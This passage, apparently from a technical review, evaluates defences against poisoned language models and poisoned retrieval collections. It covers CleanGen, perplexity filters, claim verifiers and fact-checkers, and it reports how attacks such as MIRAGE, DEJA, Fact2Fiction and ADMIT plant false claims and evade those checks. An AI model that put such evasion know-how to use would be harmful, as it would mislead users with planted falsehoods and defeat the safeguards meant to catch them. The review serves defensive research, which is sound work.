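P is the probability the target model assigns to the token, and P_ref is the probability the reference model assigns to it given the same preceding text. If the score is 20 or more, the software deletes the token and anything the target wrote after it. The reference model then supplies a token for that position, and the target continues from there.

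Suppose a trigger makes a poisoned model give the attacker's word a probability of 0.9, while the reference model gives it 0.0001. The score is 9,000, and the software replaces the word. A common word such as "the" might have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, which gives a score of only 1.6. The software doesn't replace a word just because its probability is high, since grammar or context often makes a word likely in both models.

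The target drafts four tokens at a time because the reference can score all four in one pass. Longer drafts save more passes but waste more work when an early token is suspicious. With drafts of four, CleanGen increased the average time per token by 30%.

The operator needs the target model's probabilities and control over how it picks tokens. The method therefore suits a developer or a deployer with open weights, but a reader can't use it.

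### What the filters catch

Perplexity filters work well against text that a computer has optimised without regard to readability. GCG, for example, searches for a string of tokens that pushes a model toward a chosen output, and the result usually looks like gibberish. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to measure the perplexity of documents made this way. Their median log perplexity was close to 5, compared with about 1 for genuine biomedical documents. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 150 and 2.7, and an operator could easily set a cut-off between them.

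CleanGen catches fixed phrases and some subtler behaviour. Li, Xu and colleagues tested it on five attacks against models with 7 billion parameters.

| Planted behaviour | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted sentiment | 35% | 2% |
| A fixed line of code | 45% | 0% |
| Favouring a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful replies to single messages | 77% | 3% |
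| Harmful replies in longer conversations | 65% | 2% |

The line of code was a command to print "pwned!", which a pattern list could also have found once someone knew about it. The sentiment result is more impressive because an attacker can express slanted sentiment, a form of semantic poisoning, in too many ways for any list to cover. CleanGen removed most of the slant because the reference model did not share it.

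CleanGen did little visible damage to ordinary answers. No model lost more than 0.05 points on MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a language model grades from 1 to 10. However, none of the five attacks was designed specifically to plant a false fact, so their low success rates do not directly measure how CleanGen would handle the aspirin sentence.

### Why a false statement can pass

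Perplexity cannot measure truth directly, because the truth of a text can change while its tokens stay the same. "She is the reigning world champion" may be true on Saturday and false on Sunday, after she loses the final, but the same scoring model gives it the same perplexity on both days.

That example alone does not show that perplexity filters are useless, because a filter can work without measuring truth directly, as long as false texts tend to score higher than true ones. The case against perplexity filters therefore depends on how the scores of true and false texts are distributed.

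If true and false texts have the same distribution of scores, a filter does no better than flagging texts at random. Its recall equals its false-alarm rate at every cut-off, so a filter that catches 80% of the false texts also rejects 80% of the true ones. Its AUC is 0.5, and its precision equals the share of all texts that are false.

Real distributions are rarely identical, but one false word changes a passage's perplexity very little. Take a passage of 40 tokens in which the true word would have a probability of 0.30 and the false word has 0.05. The false word is six times less likely. Perplexity averages over all 40 tokens, however, so if the others keep their probabilities, it rises by a factor of only

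(0.30 / 0.05)^(1/40) = 6^(1/40) ≈ 1.046

or about 4.6%. A passage with a perplexity of 12 would go to about 12.6. To double the perplexity, an attacker would have to replace 16 of the 40 tokens with words that are each six times less likely.

Changing one word also changes the probabilities of later tokens, because each token's probability depends on the text before it. If someone changes a word in an otherwise correct article, the rest may contradict it, making the later words more surprising. An attacker who writes the whole passage can avoid this by making the rest agree with the false claim. For example, after a passage falsely states that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, a sentence about the recommended dose is an expected continuation.

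An operator could try to reduce the dilution by scoring short stretches of text. In a stretch of five tokens, the same false word raises the perplexity by a factor of 6^(1/5), or 43%. But short stretches also vary more. Call a token's negative log-probability its surprise, and let σ be the standard deviation of surprise from token to token. If tokens vary independently, the average over n tokens has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The false word moves that average by ln 6 / n, so

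shift / ordinary spread = ln 6 / (σ√n)

With an illustrative σ of 2, the shift is 0.14 standard deviations for 40 tokens and 0.40 for five. The shift is larger over five tokens but still small, and splitting a 40-token passage into five-token stretches creates eight that could each cause a false alarm. Names, dates and doses are often improbable words even in accurate text.

If the filter could compare the passage with its true counterpart, the 39 shared tokens would largely cancel out and the factor of six would no longer be diluted. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested brand preferences this way. But a filter receives only one version of the passage. To construct the other, someone has to work out which word is doubtful and what should replace it, which already means checking a claim.

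### Measurements on retrieved passages

The most direct measurements come from attacks on retrieval systems, where researchers can compare planted passages with genuine ones. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested passages from DEJA, an attack that poisons semantically by making a model evasive. In one example, a user asks where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. The clean system answers Bass Lake, California. After the attack, the system also mentions two other lakes, cites conflicting records from an invented standards body, and advises the user to consult several sources.

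The researchers scored the passages with Meta's Llama-2-7B. For each of three datasets, they compared 236 to 275 planted passages with nearly 500 genuine ones.

| Dataset | Genuine passages, mean perplexity | Planted passages, mean perplexity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1) | 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1) | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
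| FiQA | 20.1 (standard deviation 13.9) | 11.4 (standard deviation 1.9) | 0.197 |

On Natural Questions, the filter was barely better than guessing. The mean score for genuine passages was more than twice that for planted ones, but the AUC shows that the planted passage scored higher in slightly more than half of all pairs. A few very odd genuine passages, such as fragments of tables, probably pull up the mean. A cut-off high enough to spare them would let every typical planted passage through.

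A rise of 4.6% is also small compared with the spread. On FiQA, a collection of finance questions and answers, it would add about 0.9 to the genuine mean of 20.1, or one fifteenth of the standard deviation.

On FiQA, the filter ranked most pairs the wrong way round because the planted passages read more smoothly than the genuine ones, many of which were posts on an investment forum. Reversing the filter, so that it rejects passages with low perplexity, would give an AUC of 0.803. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues object that this would penalise the most reliable genuine passages, though they do not report how many it would reject. Because the reversed filter would be detecting the even prose of a language model, an attacker could evade it by writing less evenly, and it would also reject honest documents that people had polished with a chatbot.

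HotpotQA is the exception to the general failure, with an AUC of 0.760, well above chance. The filter's usefulness there depends on how the scores of planted and genuine passages are distributed. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 26% of the planted passages. In a collection with 10 planted passages and 10,000 genuine ones, it would flag about 500 genuine passages along with two or three planted ones. The researchers also judge that any effective cut-off would reject many legitimate documents. The signal might still help decide which documents a person should inspect first.

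Each passage that DEJA plants begins by repeating the user's question, which is a more obvious weakness than its perplexity and one a pattern rule could look for. Removing the question on HotpotQA reduced the share of planted passages among the search results from 98.7% to 71.0%, so the rule would make the attack less reliable but would not stop it.

Chen, He and colleagues developed MIRAGE, an attack that plants false claims rather than evasive answers. It repeatedly revises a genuine document so that retrieval software returns it for many likely questions and a model treats the false claim as true. The resulting documents had a median log-perplexity of about 1, similar to that of genuine ones. The researchers call the two distributions indistinguishable, based on plots and medians.

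They also used GPT-4o mini as a filter, asking it to tell poisoned documents from genuine ones. Such a filter can use the model's medical knowledge as well as the wording. The table compares MIRAGE with six other attacks on BioASQ, a collection of biomedical literature. The success column counts only cases in which the search ranked the planted document in the top five.

| Attack | How the planted text looks | Retrieved | Success when retrieved | Caught by GPT-4o mini |
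|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimised string | 0% | – | 100% |
| DIGA | Text mutated to rank higher | 0.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Corpus poisoning | Tokens swapped to match questions | 66.0% | 37.6% | 86.4% |
| Prompt injection | Direct instruction to the model | 59.6% | 38.9% | 27.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | Fluent text after sample questions | 69.6% | 56.3% | 1.1% |
| PARADOX | Fluent text | 38.8% | 65.0% | 0.6% |
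| MIRAGE | Fluent text | 75.7% | 78.3% | 2.6% |

The filter found every document from the two attacks that almost never worked, and nearly none from the three that worked best. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks, which normally require information about the user's question or the retrieval software, because Chen, He and colleagues withheld that information from all the attacks. This does not explain the pattern in the last column, though. GPT-4o mini recognised damaged text but missed nearly all the false documents that read well.

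The filter flagged no genuine documents, so a stricter prompt might have caught more of the planted ones while raising some false alarms. This single result does not show how many false alarms would come with each extra detection, or how a larger, more recent model would perform. BioASQ draws on specialised research, and a small model may not have learned the relevant facts.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison, with a similar result for perplexity. It tested 13 attacks and seven defences, using 100 target questions for each type of attack and averaging five runs. These are some of the results for Natural Questions.

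| Attack | Aim | Success without a defence | Success with a perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | False answer | 62% | 60% |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised against the retriever | False answer | 64% | 63% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | False answer | 88% | 89% |
| Jamming with optimised text | Refusal to answer | 59% | 63% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal when a trigger appears | 99% | 100% |

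Across all 13 attacks, the filter changed the success rate by no more than four percentage points, and sometimes increased it. If the filter had removed most of the planted passages, the success rates would have fallen sharply.

This result also limits the claim that perplexity filters catch optimised text. AgentPoison and the second version of PoisonedRAG both use optimisation, yet they passed. One reason may be that a few optimised tokens add little to the average for a longer fluent passage. Another may be that some genuine passages in Natural Questions are odd enough to force the operator to set a high cut-off. By contrast, the GCG documents that stood out clearly in the MIRAGE tests consisted entirely of optimised text.

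Adding true documents to the collection reduced the attacks' success far more than filtering did. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added more passages with the correct answers, the success rate of PoisonedRAG without retriever access fell from 62% to 11%, and AgentPoison's fell from 99% to 5%. Some of the true passages displaced planted ones from the search results, and others gave the model evidence against the false answer.

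### The missing test on poisoned models

All of these measurements concern documents that an attacker wrote for a system to retrieve. No one seems to have published an equivalent test on answers from a model with poisoned training data or weights. Han, Nebelung and colleagues measured the perplexity of edited models on general text, so their results do not show whether a filter could separate the models' false answers from true ones.

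The DEJA measurements do not isolate the effect of falsehood, because the retrieved genuine and planted passages differ in authorship, style and subject matter as well as in reliability. Any of these differences can change the perplexity, and on FiQA style seems to have outweighed the others. The AUCs do indicate how a filter would perform against that attack.

A better test would start with a clean model and a copy edited to state false facts. Researchers could ask both the same questions, keep the pairs in which one answer is true and the other false, and match them for length and style. They could then score the answers with several independent models and report an AUC for each scoring model. Independence matters because a model that picks the most likely token at every step tends to give its own text a low perplexity. A deployer who scored a poisoned model's answers with that same model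 would be measuring how strongly it had learned the false facts.

### What a better-informed reference model can do

A token-level filter can detect some false statements if it uses a second, reference model that has learned the relevant facts. Suppose a user asks whether aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, and a poisoned model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95. A reference model trained on plenty of sound medical text might give "Yes" a probability of 0.02. The suspicion score, which is the ratio of these probabilities, is then 47.5, and CleanGen replaces the word, probably with "No".

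This still counts as token-level analysis because the filter does not consult a medical source. But the reference model's probabilities reflect what people have written about aspirin and stroke, so the filter indirectly uses that knowledge. CleanGen scores each token separately and compares two models on the same text, so dilution is not a problem here.

However, a score of 20 is hard to reach. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the reference must give the token a probability of 5% or less. In the aspirin example, it would have to put "Yes" at 4.75% or below. If the reference instead gave 80% to "No", the correct answer, and 20% to "Yes", the falsehood would pass even with a threshold of 5, the lowest that Li, Xu and colleagues tried. A longer false explanation could also pass if each word were only three or four times more likely under the target than under the reference. The combined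 ratio over a whole sentence might be enormous, but CleanGen checks one token at a time.

The method offers little protection on subjects where the reference model lacks information, such as recent events, rare diseases and a hospital's own procedures. If the model gives no dose a high probability, a wrong number may look no more suspicious than the right one. The replacement may also be wrong, since it comes from the same model.

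The method also fails if both models have learned the same falsehood. Li, Xu and colleagues allow for a poisoned reference model, provided a different attacker poisoned it. When they combined models with different planted behaviours, attack success was at most 5%. They acknowledge that a reference with the same trigger would break the method. This is a realistic concern for false facts in web text, because many developers train on overlapping collections. A false claim repeated on many web pages could reach both the target and the reference, even if the attacker didn't know which models a deployer would pair.

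Even a large disagreement does not show which model is right. The reference model is usually weaker, so it may assign a low probability to a true but obscure statement and replace it with a familiar error. On prompts without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens, which could still mean up to ten replacements in a 200-token answer. Most would probably be harmless changes of wording, but MT-bench scores are too coarse to show whether one of them altered a drug's name or dose. Testing factual accuracy on difficult questions, with and without CleanGen, would measure any loss of accuracy.

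### What the theorems prove

Two theoretical papers make stronger claims about what detectors can and cannot do. Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether an algorithm can learn to recognise that a model makes false statements. Their result covers falsehoods from any cause, including planted ones.

In this framework, K is the set of all correct statements. The detector has a possibly infinite list of candidate sets that includes K, but it is not told which one is K. It receives correct statements one at a time, in any order, and every member of K appears eventually. It can also check whether the model would produce a particular statement. After each example, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces anything outside K. It succeeds if it makes only a finite number of wrong guesses.

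Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues prove that this is possible only for collections of candidates in which an algorithm could also identify K itself from correct examples. Most infinite collections do not allow that. A small case, adapted from an argument that the computer scientist Mark Gold published in 1967, shows the difficulty. Let the possible statements be s_1, s_2, s_3 and so on, and let the candidates be

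K_1 = {s_1}, K_2 = {s_1, s_2}, K_3 = {s_1, s_2, s_3}, …, and K_∞ = all the statements.

Suppose the model produces every statement. If K is K_1, the model makes errors, so a detector that is shown only s_1, over and over, must eventually report them. An adversary then starts showing s_2 as well. The examples now fit K_2, under which the model still makes errors, so the detector must report errors again. The adversary then adds s_3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so K is K_∞ and the model never made an error, yet the detector has reported errors infinitely many times. A detector that stops reporting errors at some stage avoids this, but it is then wrong if K is the finite set it has been shown so far.

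Detection is difficult because the detector is given only correct statements as examples. A statement missing from them may be false, or it may be true and appear later. A perplexity filter whose operator sets the cut-off on clean text has a similar problem, because it has no examples of false text.

In this framework, detection becomes possible for any countable collection of candidates if the detector also receives false statements marked as false, and every possible statement eventually appears with its label. The detector can assume that the model makes no errors until it sees a statement marked false that the model would produce. If the model does make an error, that statement eventually appears with its label, and the detector is right from then on.

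We can learn little about error rates from either result. The impossibility theorem assumes an adversarial order of examples and requires the detector to be right forever after some point, so it does not rule out a detector that judges 99% of everyday answers correctly. It also concerns whether a model ever makes an error, while a filter usually has to judge one answer. The positive theorem is just as far from practice, because it sets no limit on how long detection takes and requires experts to label every statement eventually, including the one the attacker chose. Neither theorem covers a detector that can look up an unfamiliar statement in a reliable reference, which would be a different source of information from either kind of example.

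Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can perfectly block forbidden content according to its meaning, because a language model can write computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that recognised every program with some forbidden effect would have to be such an algorithm. They add that a user can evade the filter by asking the model to encode its answer, or by requesting a forbidden text in harmless-looking pieces and assembling them.

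The theorem assumes arbitrary programs with unlimited time and memory, and a filter that always reaches a correct decision. The theorem allows a filter that rejects every program it cannot analyse, although such a filter will reject some harmless ones. The encoding argument assumes a user who wants the forbidden content and helps to hide it, whereas the victim of factual poisoning wants a correct answer and reads the output without decoding it. The undecidability of program behaviour does not prevent anyone from checking the clinical evidence on whether aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke.

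## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

A verifier that searches for evidence has information that a token-level filter lacks. For example, it can compare an answer about aspirin and hemorrhagic stroke with what doctors have written on the subject. Its verdict depends on the search, the model that reads the results, and the documents themselves, some of which an attacker may have written.

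### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. It slows clotting and treats hemorrhagic stroke." Most verifiers first have a language model split the answer into claims: "Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899", "It slows clotting" and "It treats hemorrhagic stroke". If the model leaves out the last claim, the false statement reaches the reader unchecked. The model can also drop a condition, such as by shortening "Aspirin lowers the risk of another stroke if the first was ischemic" to "Aspirin lowers the risk of another stroke", which is misleading.

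*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims that several verifiers extracted from long answers with reference lists. It used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The splitter in FActScore, a 2023 method, scored 59% on one benchmark and 31% on another. After inspecting cases, the researchers suspect that such splitters produce too many tiny or redundant claims. This wastes searches, but missing a claim is more dangerous, and F1 alone does not show how often claims were missed.

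The model next rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, replacing "It" with "Aspirin". In an answer that compares aspirin with alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, the model could replace "it" with the wrong drug, and the verifier would then check a claim that is not in the answer.

The software then searches for evidence on each claim. A search engine's short extract may omit the sentence that settles the question, so FaStFact, a verifier described in *ElementCheck* (2026), reads longer passages. Some claims also need several documents. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France". To confirm it, a verifier must find that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. A search for the original claim could easily miss the passage about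 Alder, which mentions neither Acme nor its founder.

A language model classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or not settling it. The model can make a mistake even when the page is accurate. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Pages on the subject mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, so a model can easily pick the wrong year.

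Pavlíček and colleagues measured how often a verifier fails even when it has the right evidence. They tested an open 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC, a set of real claims with evidence from the web. In one test, the collections held only passages that annotators had linked to the claims. A single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as true or false, and the model had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them.

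In 15 of the 33 cases, the model abstained. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but the software's consistency rules overturned it. One rule accepts a verdict only if the model has also marked a passage as pointing the same way. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, and a passage stated that the holiday honours them. The model's reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported". Because the model had marked no passage as supporting the claim, the software changed the verdict to "not enough information". Letting the model search repeatedly took two to nine times as many model calls and did not consistently improve the results, since the evidence was already there.

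Finally, the software combines the verdicts on the claims into a result for the whole answer. How it combines them determines whether one planted falsehood stands out.

### Scoring a whole answer

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. It compares each claim with a fixed source, such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. For claims c_1 to c_n and a source K,

FActScore = (1/n) Σ s(c_i, K)

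where s is 1 if K supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The aspirin answer has two supported claims out of three and scores 0.67. A true claim that the source happens not to cover counts against the answer just as a false one does.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced the fixed source with Google Search. For each claim, a language model writes a query, reads the results, and may search again before deciding whether they support the claim. Zheng and colleagues count up to 13 calls for a single claim: two to make the claim self-contained and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to search, and one for the verdict. Web search covers far more subjects than any fixed source, but it returns pages that anyone could have published.

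Both methods were designed to measure how factual a model's writing is, and an average suits that purpose. It works badly as an alarm. An answer with 29 true claims and one dangerous false one scores

29/30 ≈ 0.967

so an operator who accepts everything above 0.95 would let it through. A wrong treatment also costs no more than a wrong founding date. An attacker could raise the score further by making the answer longer, since one false claim among 100 gives 0.99.

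The alternative is to reject an answer if any claim fails. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) applies this rule to the parts of a complex claim, which counts as supported only if every part does. For a long answer, the rule produces many false alarms. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of true claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it clears an answer with 30 true claims is

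0.95^30 ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. To clear 90% of such answers, it could wrongly flag only 1 − 0.9^(1/30), or about 0.35%, of true claims. In practice, the errors will not be fully independent. A verifier that finds few sources on a subject will probably flag several claims in the same answer, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer answers and lets more of the others through.

### The accuracy and cost of current verifiers

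Zheng and colleagues compared older and newer verifiers on two benchmarks. The first is a cleaned version of the test set published with VeriFastScore, a 2025 verifier, and contains 22,532 claims. The second, FaStFact-Bench, contains 6,954 claims with human labels. The table gives each verifier's macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a verifier cannot score well by accepting everything. It also gives the share of unsupported claims each verifier accepted and its average number of searches per answer.

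| Verifier | Searches | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore | Unsupported accepted | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | Unsupported accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0 | 49.5% | 89.2% | 54.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 65.1% | 68.8% | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8% | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4% | 64.0% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6% | 38.3% | 65.0% | 36.3% |
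| EAVer with Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 73.4% | 41.6% | 74.1% | 35.9% |

The researchers built their own verifier, EAVer, by training a small open model on 1,447 worked examples of checking an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the examples with access to the correct labels. EAVer groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on the results, and uses the note to check the other claims in the group.

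The best verifiers in the table still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Searching did not guarantee a better result, since Claude Opus 4.8 without search did better than SAFE on FaStFact-Bench. That comparison puts SAFE at a slight disadvantage because it ran on the older GPT-4.1, and models stronger than any in the table have since been released. The benchmarks also contain ordinary language-model errors, which nobody designed to pass a check.

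EAVer could be vulnerable to poisoning because it skips searches when its confidence is high. On VeriFastScore, about 85% of its high-confidence judgments were correct. But if it had learned the same planted falsehood as the chatbot, it might judge the falsehood true with high confidence and never search for evidence.

These error rates make flagging whole answers nearly useless. Suppose a verifier accepts 36% of false claims, as EAVer roughly did on FaStFact-Bench, and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. Under the strict rule, it flags about 92% of answers with 29 true claims and one false one (1 − 0.36 × 0.95^29), but it also flags about 79% of answers with 30 true claims (1 − 0.95^30). Marking individual claims shows the reader which ones to check, and an operator can have doses and treatments verified more carefully than dates.

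Judging the claims is cheap. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports that it cost $149.82 to have OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge 27,751 claims from medical answers, with one request per claim. That is about half a cent per claim, or 16 cents for an answer with 30 claims. This price is for a low reasoning setting and a batch service for jobs that can wait, and it excludes the searches. Judging would probably cost more for a chatbot that has to answer within seconds.

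Adding a few worked examples to the prompt takes little effort and can also improve a verifier. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested 12 general language models and one specialised verifier on examples from 14 benchmarks, and found that worked examples in the prompt significantly raised the general models' macro-F1.

Labeling errors limit how precisely a benchmark can measure a verifier's accuracy. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a perfect verifier would score only about 90%. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a benchmark of 944 claims from 20 long research reports written by AI systems. After the first round of expert checking, only 60.8% of the labels were correct on a small set of claims with trusted answers. Three rounds of audits, in which verifiers challenged the labels, raised this to 90.9%.

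### When the collection already contains the answer

Aldahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Toward a Safer Web*, report one of the largest gains from retrieval. They asked Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, whether headlines contained misinformation. Without retrieval, it correctly classified 53.3% of 5,000 false headlines and 68.6% of 2,000 true ones. With retrieval, it correctly classified 99.8% of the false headlines and 85.3% of the true ones.

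The collection, however, contained only the same 5,000 false headlines. For each question, the software fetched the most similar headline from this list, and the model decided whether the two had the same content. The test therefore shows that the system can recognise a falsehood already on its list. A new false headline has no matching entry, so the system would normally classify it as true. The researchers had collected 20,950 false headlines from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, so they could have tested new false headlines using the nearly 16,000 they left out.

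A list of known falsehoods is still useful against attackers who reuse old material. When the researchers had a model turn the headlines into multiple-choice questions, long articles or texts in five other languages, the system still recognised between 95% and 99% of the false ones. But it also flagged 295 of the 2,000 true headlines, and such errors would matter more on an ordinary website. If only 1% of the headlines there were false, about 94% of the system's warnings would be about true ones.

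Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much small collections of annotated evidence can inflate a verifier's accuracy. They retested the same model on the same claims, replacing those collections with either about 20 million Wikipedia passages or the archived web pages gathered for each AVeriTeC claim. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and none of the more elaborate search methods recovered the loss. They also cite Glockner and colleagues, who found that the evidence for most of the false claims in one web-based dataset included material from published fact-checks. A verifier can score well on such a dataset by copying a fact-checker's verdict, but no such verdict will exist for a falsehood that an attacker has just invented.

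The benefit of searching also seems to depend on the subject. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that web search improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims from FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia. Models' training data probably includes most of Wikipedia, so searching it again may add little.

### Planting evidence for the fact-checker

An attacker who can add documents to the collection can also mislead the verifier that searches it. Some newer verifiers seem harder to mislead because they split a claim into narrower questions and search for each one separately. Those searches may not retrieve a false document about the main claim, and accurate answers to the narrower questions may show that the document is false.

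*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on two such systems, DEFAME and InFact. The attacker submits a claim, reads the fact-checker's explanation of its verdict, and plants evidence that contradicts the points the explanation relies on. The researchers tested each system only on AVeriTeC claims it had judged correctly before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Each claim had its own evidence collection, averaging 823 genuine items, so a poisoning rate of 1% means about eight planted items. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse.

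| Attack at a 1% poisoning rate | System | No defence | Reworded claim | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | DEFAME | 33.5% | 34.2% | 10.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | InFact | 35.8% | 35.4% | 13.9% |
| Fact2Fiction | DEFAME | 42.4% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| Fact2Fiction | InFact | 46.0% | 39.4% | 26.6% |

Rewording the claim before checking it made little difference. The clustering defence divides the retrieved texts into two groups by their embeddings and removes a group if its members are unusually similar. This works better against PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts all address the same claim, than against Fact2Fiction, whose texts answer different questions. Even with clustering, Fact2Fiction caused each system to give a wrong verdict or become undecided on about 47% of the claims. The researchers do not report how many genuine documents the clustering removed.

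Dividing the claim offered almost no protection against this attack. At the same poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 43.4% of the time against a simple system that searched only for the main claim. Planted texts made up only a quarter of the evidence InFact retrieved, yet the attack reversed nearly half of its verdicts.

Publishing explanations helps the attacker. When He and colleagues spread the planted texts evenly, instead of using the explanation to target the most important questions, the attack's success rate fell to 34.6% on DEFAME and 33.6% on InFact. If a fact-checker hid its explanations, about a third of the attacks would still succeed, and readers could no longer see why it reached a verdict. Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in the main experiments.

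*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a few planted passages compete with sound evidence. The attack tests a draft passage against a stand-in for the fact-checker and revises it until the stand-in returns the false verdict. Writing 65 successful passages for FEVER claims cost an average of about 1.3 cents each. The researchers tested 11 language models on 100 claims from each of four collections, two built on Wikipedia and two on health or science texts.

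The paper reports an average attack success rate of 86% with less than one passage in a million poisoned. That average appears to come from tests in which the attacker planted five passages and the system read five, so everything the model read could have been planted. The poisoning rate also applies only to the Wikipedia collections, which have 5.4 million passages each, while the health and science collections have about 7,000 and 5,000.

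The tests that retrieved ten passages are more informative, because at least five of the passages were genuine. The table gives the attack's success against GPT-4o in these tests, without a defence and with three defences that combine evidence in different ways.

| Collection | One planted, no defence | Five planted, no defence | Vote by passage | Vote by group | Grouping with the model's own knowledge |
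|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 44% | 63% | 93% | 54% | 33% |
| HealthVer | 21% | 59% | 78% | 43% | 47% |
| SciFact | 48% | 82% | 98% | 52% | 62% |
| Climate-FEVER | 40% | 67% | 87% | 48% | 43% |

A single planted passage among ten thus reversed between a fifth and a half of the verdicts. Letting each passage vote separately made the attack more successful. The five planted passages all give the same clear verdict, while some of the genuine ones probably do not settle the claim alone. Grouping the passages before judging them and adding a passage the model wrote from memory both helped, but the attack still succeeded at least a third of the time.

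A perplexity detector had an AUC of 0.23, so it usually rated planted passages as less suspicious than genuine ones, as in the DEJA tests on finance posts. The exact figure is uncertain because Wu, Liu and colleagues name only a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into tokens, as the basis for the scores. A tokeniser assigns no probabilities, so they must have used a model they do not identify. A classifier trained to detect fake news did no better and labelled nearly all the planted passages as real.

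A person who reads the fact-checker's explanation may not notice the attack either. By the researchers' count, every successful attack produced an explanation that supported the false verdict. But they also describe models that gave the wrong verdict while expressing doubts about the evidence, so they may have been too strict about what counts as a warning. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and later ones may weigh conflicting passages better.

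### Filtering documents by what they assert

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) filters the documents by content in two stages. A language model first lists each document's entities (people, places and things), the relations between them, and the document's apparent purpose. For a document on aspirin, the relations might include "aspirin – slows – clotting".

In the first stage, the software checks each document for two signs of poisoning. One is closeness to the centre of a cluster of similar documents, which is typical of texts written from one template. (The paper's formula has the inequality reversed, presumably by mistake.) The other is a pattern of entities and relations unlike those in ten documents that the researchers verified by hand. In their example, a genuine article on a French pilot connects many facts, while the poisoned one contains an isolated claim. The software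 removes a document only if it shows both signs, which reduces the risk of discarding useful material.

In the second stage, after the search, the language model compares each retrieved document with the question, the other documents, and information it learned in training. It discards documents it classifies as poisoned, irrelevant or contradictory, and answers from the rest.

The researchers tested SeCon-RAG as a defence for question-answering systems, mainly against PoisonedRAG. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on HotpotQA in the settings they label 20% and 100% poisoning. TrustRAG, an earlier defence, also removes tight clusters and resolves conflicts between documents.

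| Poisoning | Measure | No defence | TrustRAG | SeCon-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Attack success | 30.5% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| 20% | Correct answers | 45.5% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| 100% | Attack success | 81.8% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 100% | Correct answers | 11.9% | 80.9% | 83.6% |

Both defences stopped most of the attacks, but SeCon-RAG was only slightly better than TrustRAG. The averages have a reported error of one percentage point, so some of these differences may be due to chance. SeCon-RAG also takes longer. On Natural Questions with heavy poisoning, it took 1.06 minutes per batch, compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG.

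The check for conflicts contributed most to the defense. Removing it from a system built on Mistral-12B raised the attack's success on heavily poisoned HotpotQA from 8% to 56%, while removing the first stage raised it to 25%. Under heavy poisoning, GPT-4o with SeCon-RAG answered almost as many questions correctly as it did with clean documents, probably because it had learned many of the answers to these well-known test questions in training and did not use the documents. A hospital that uses retrieval because the model was not trained on its guidelines could not rely on that prior training.

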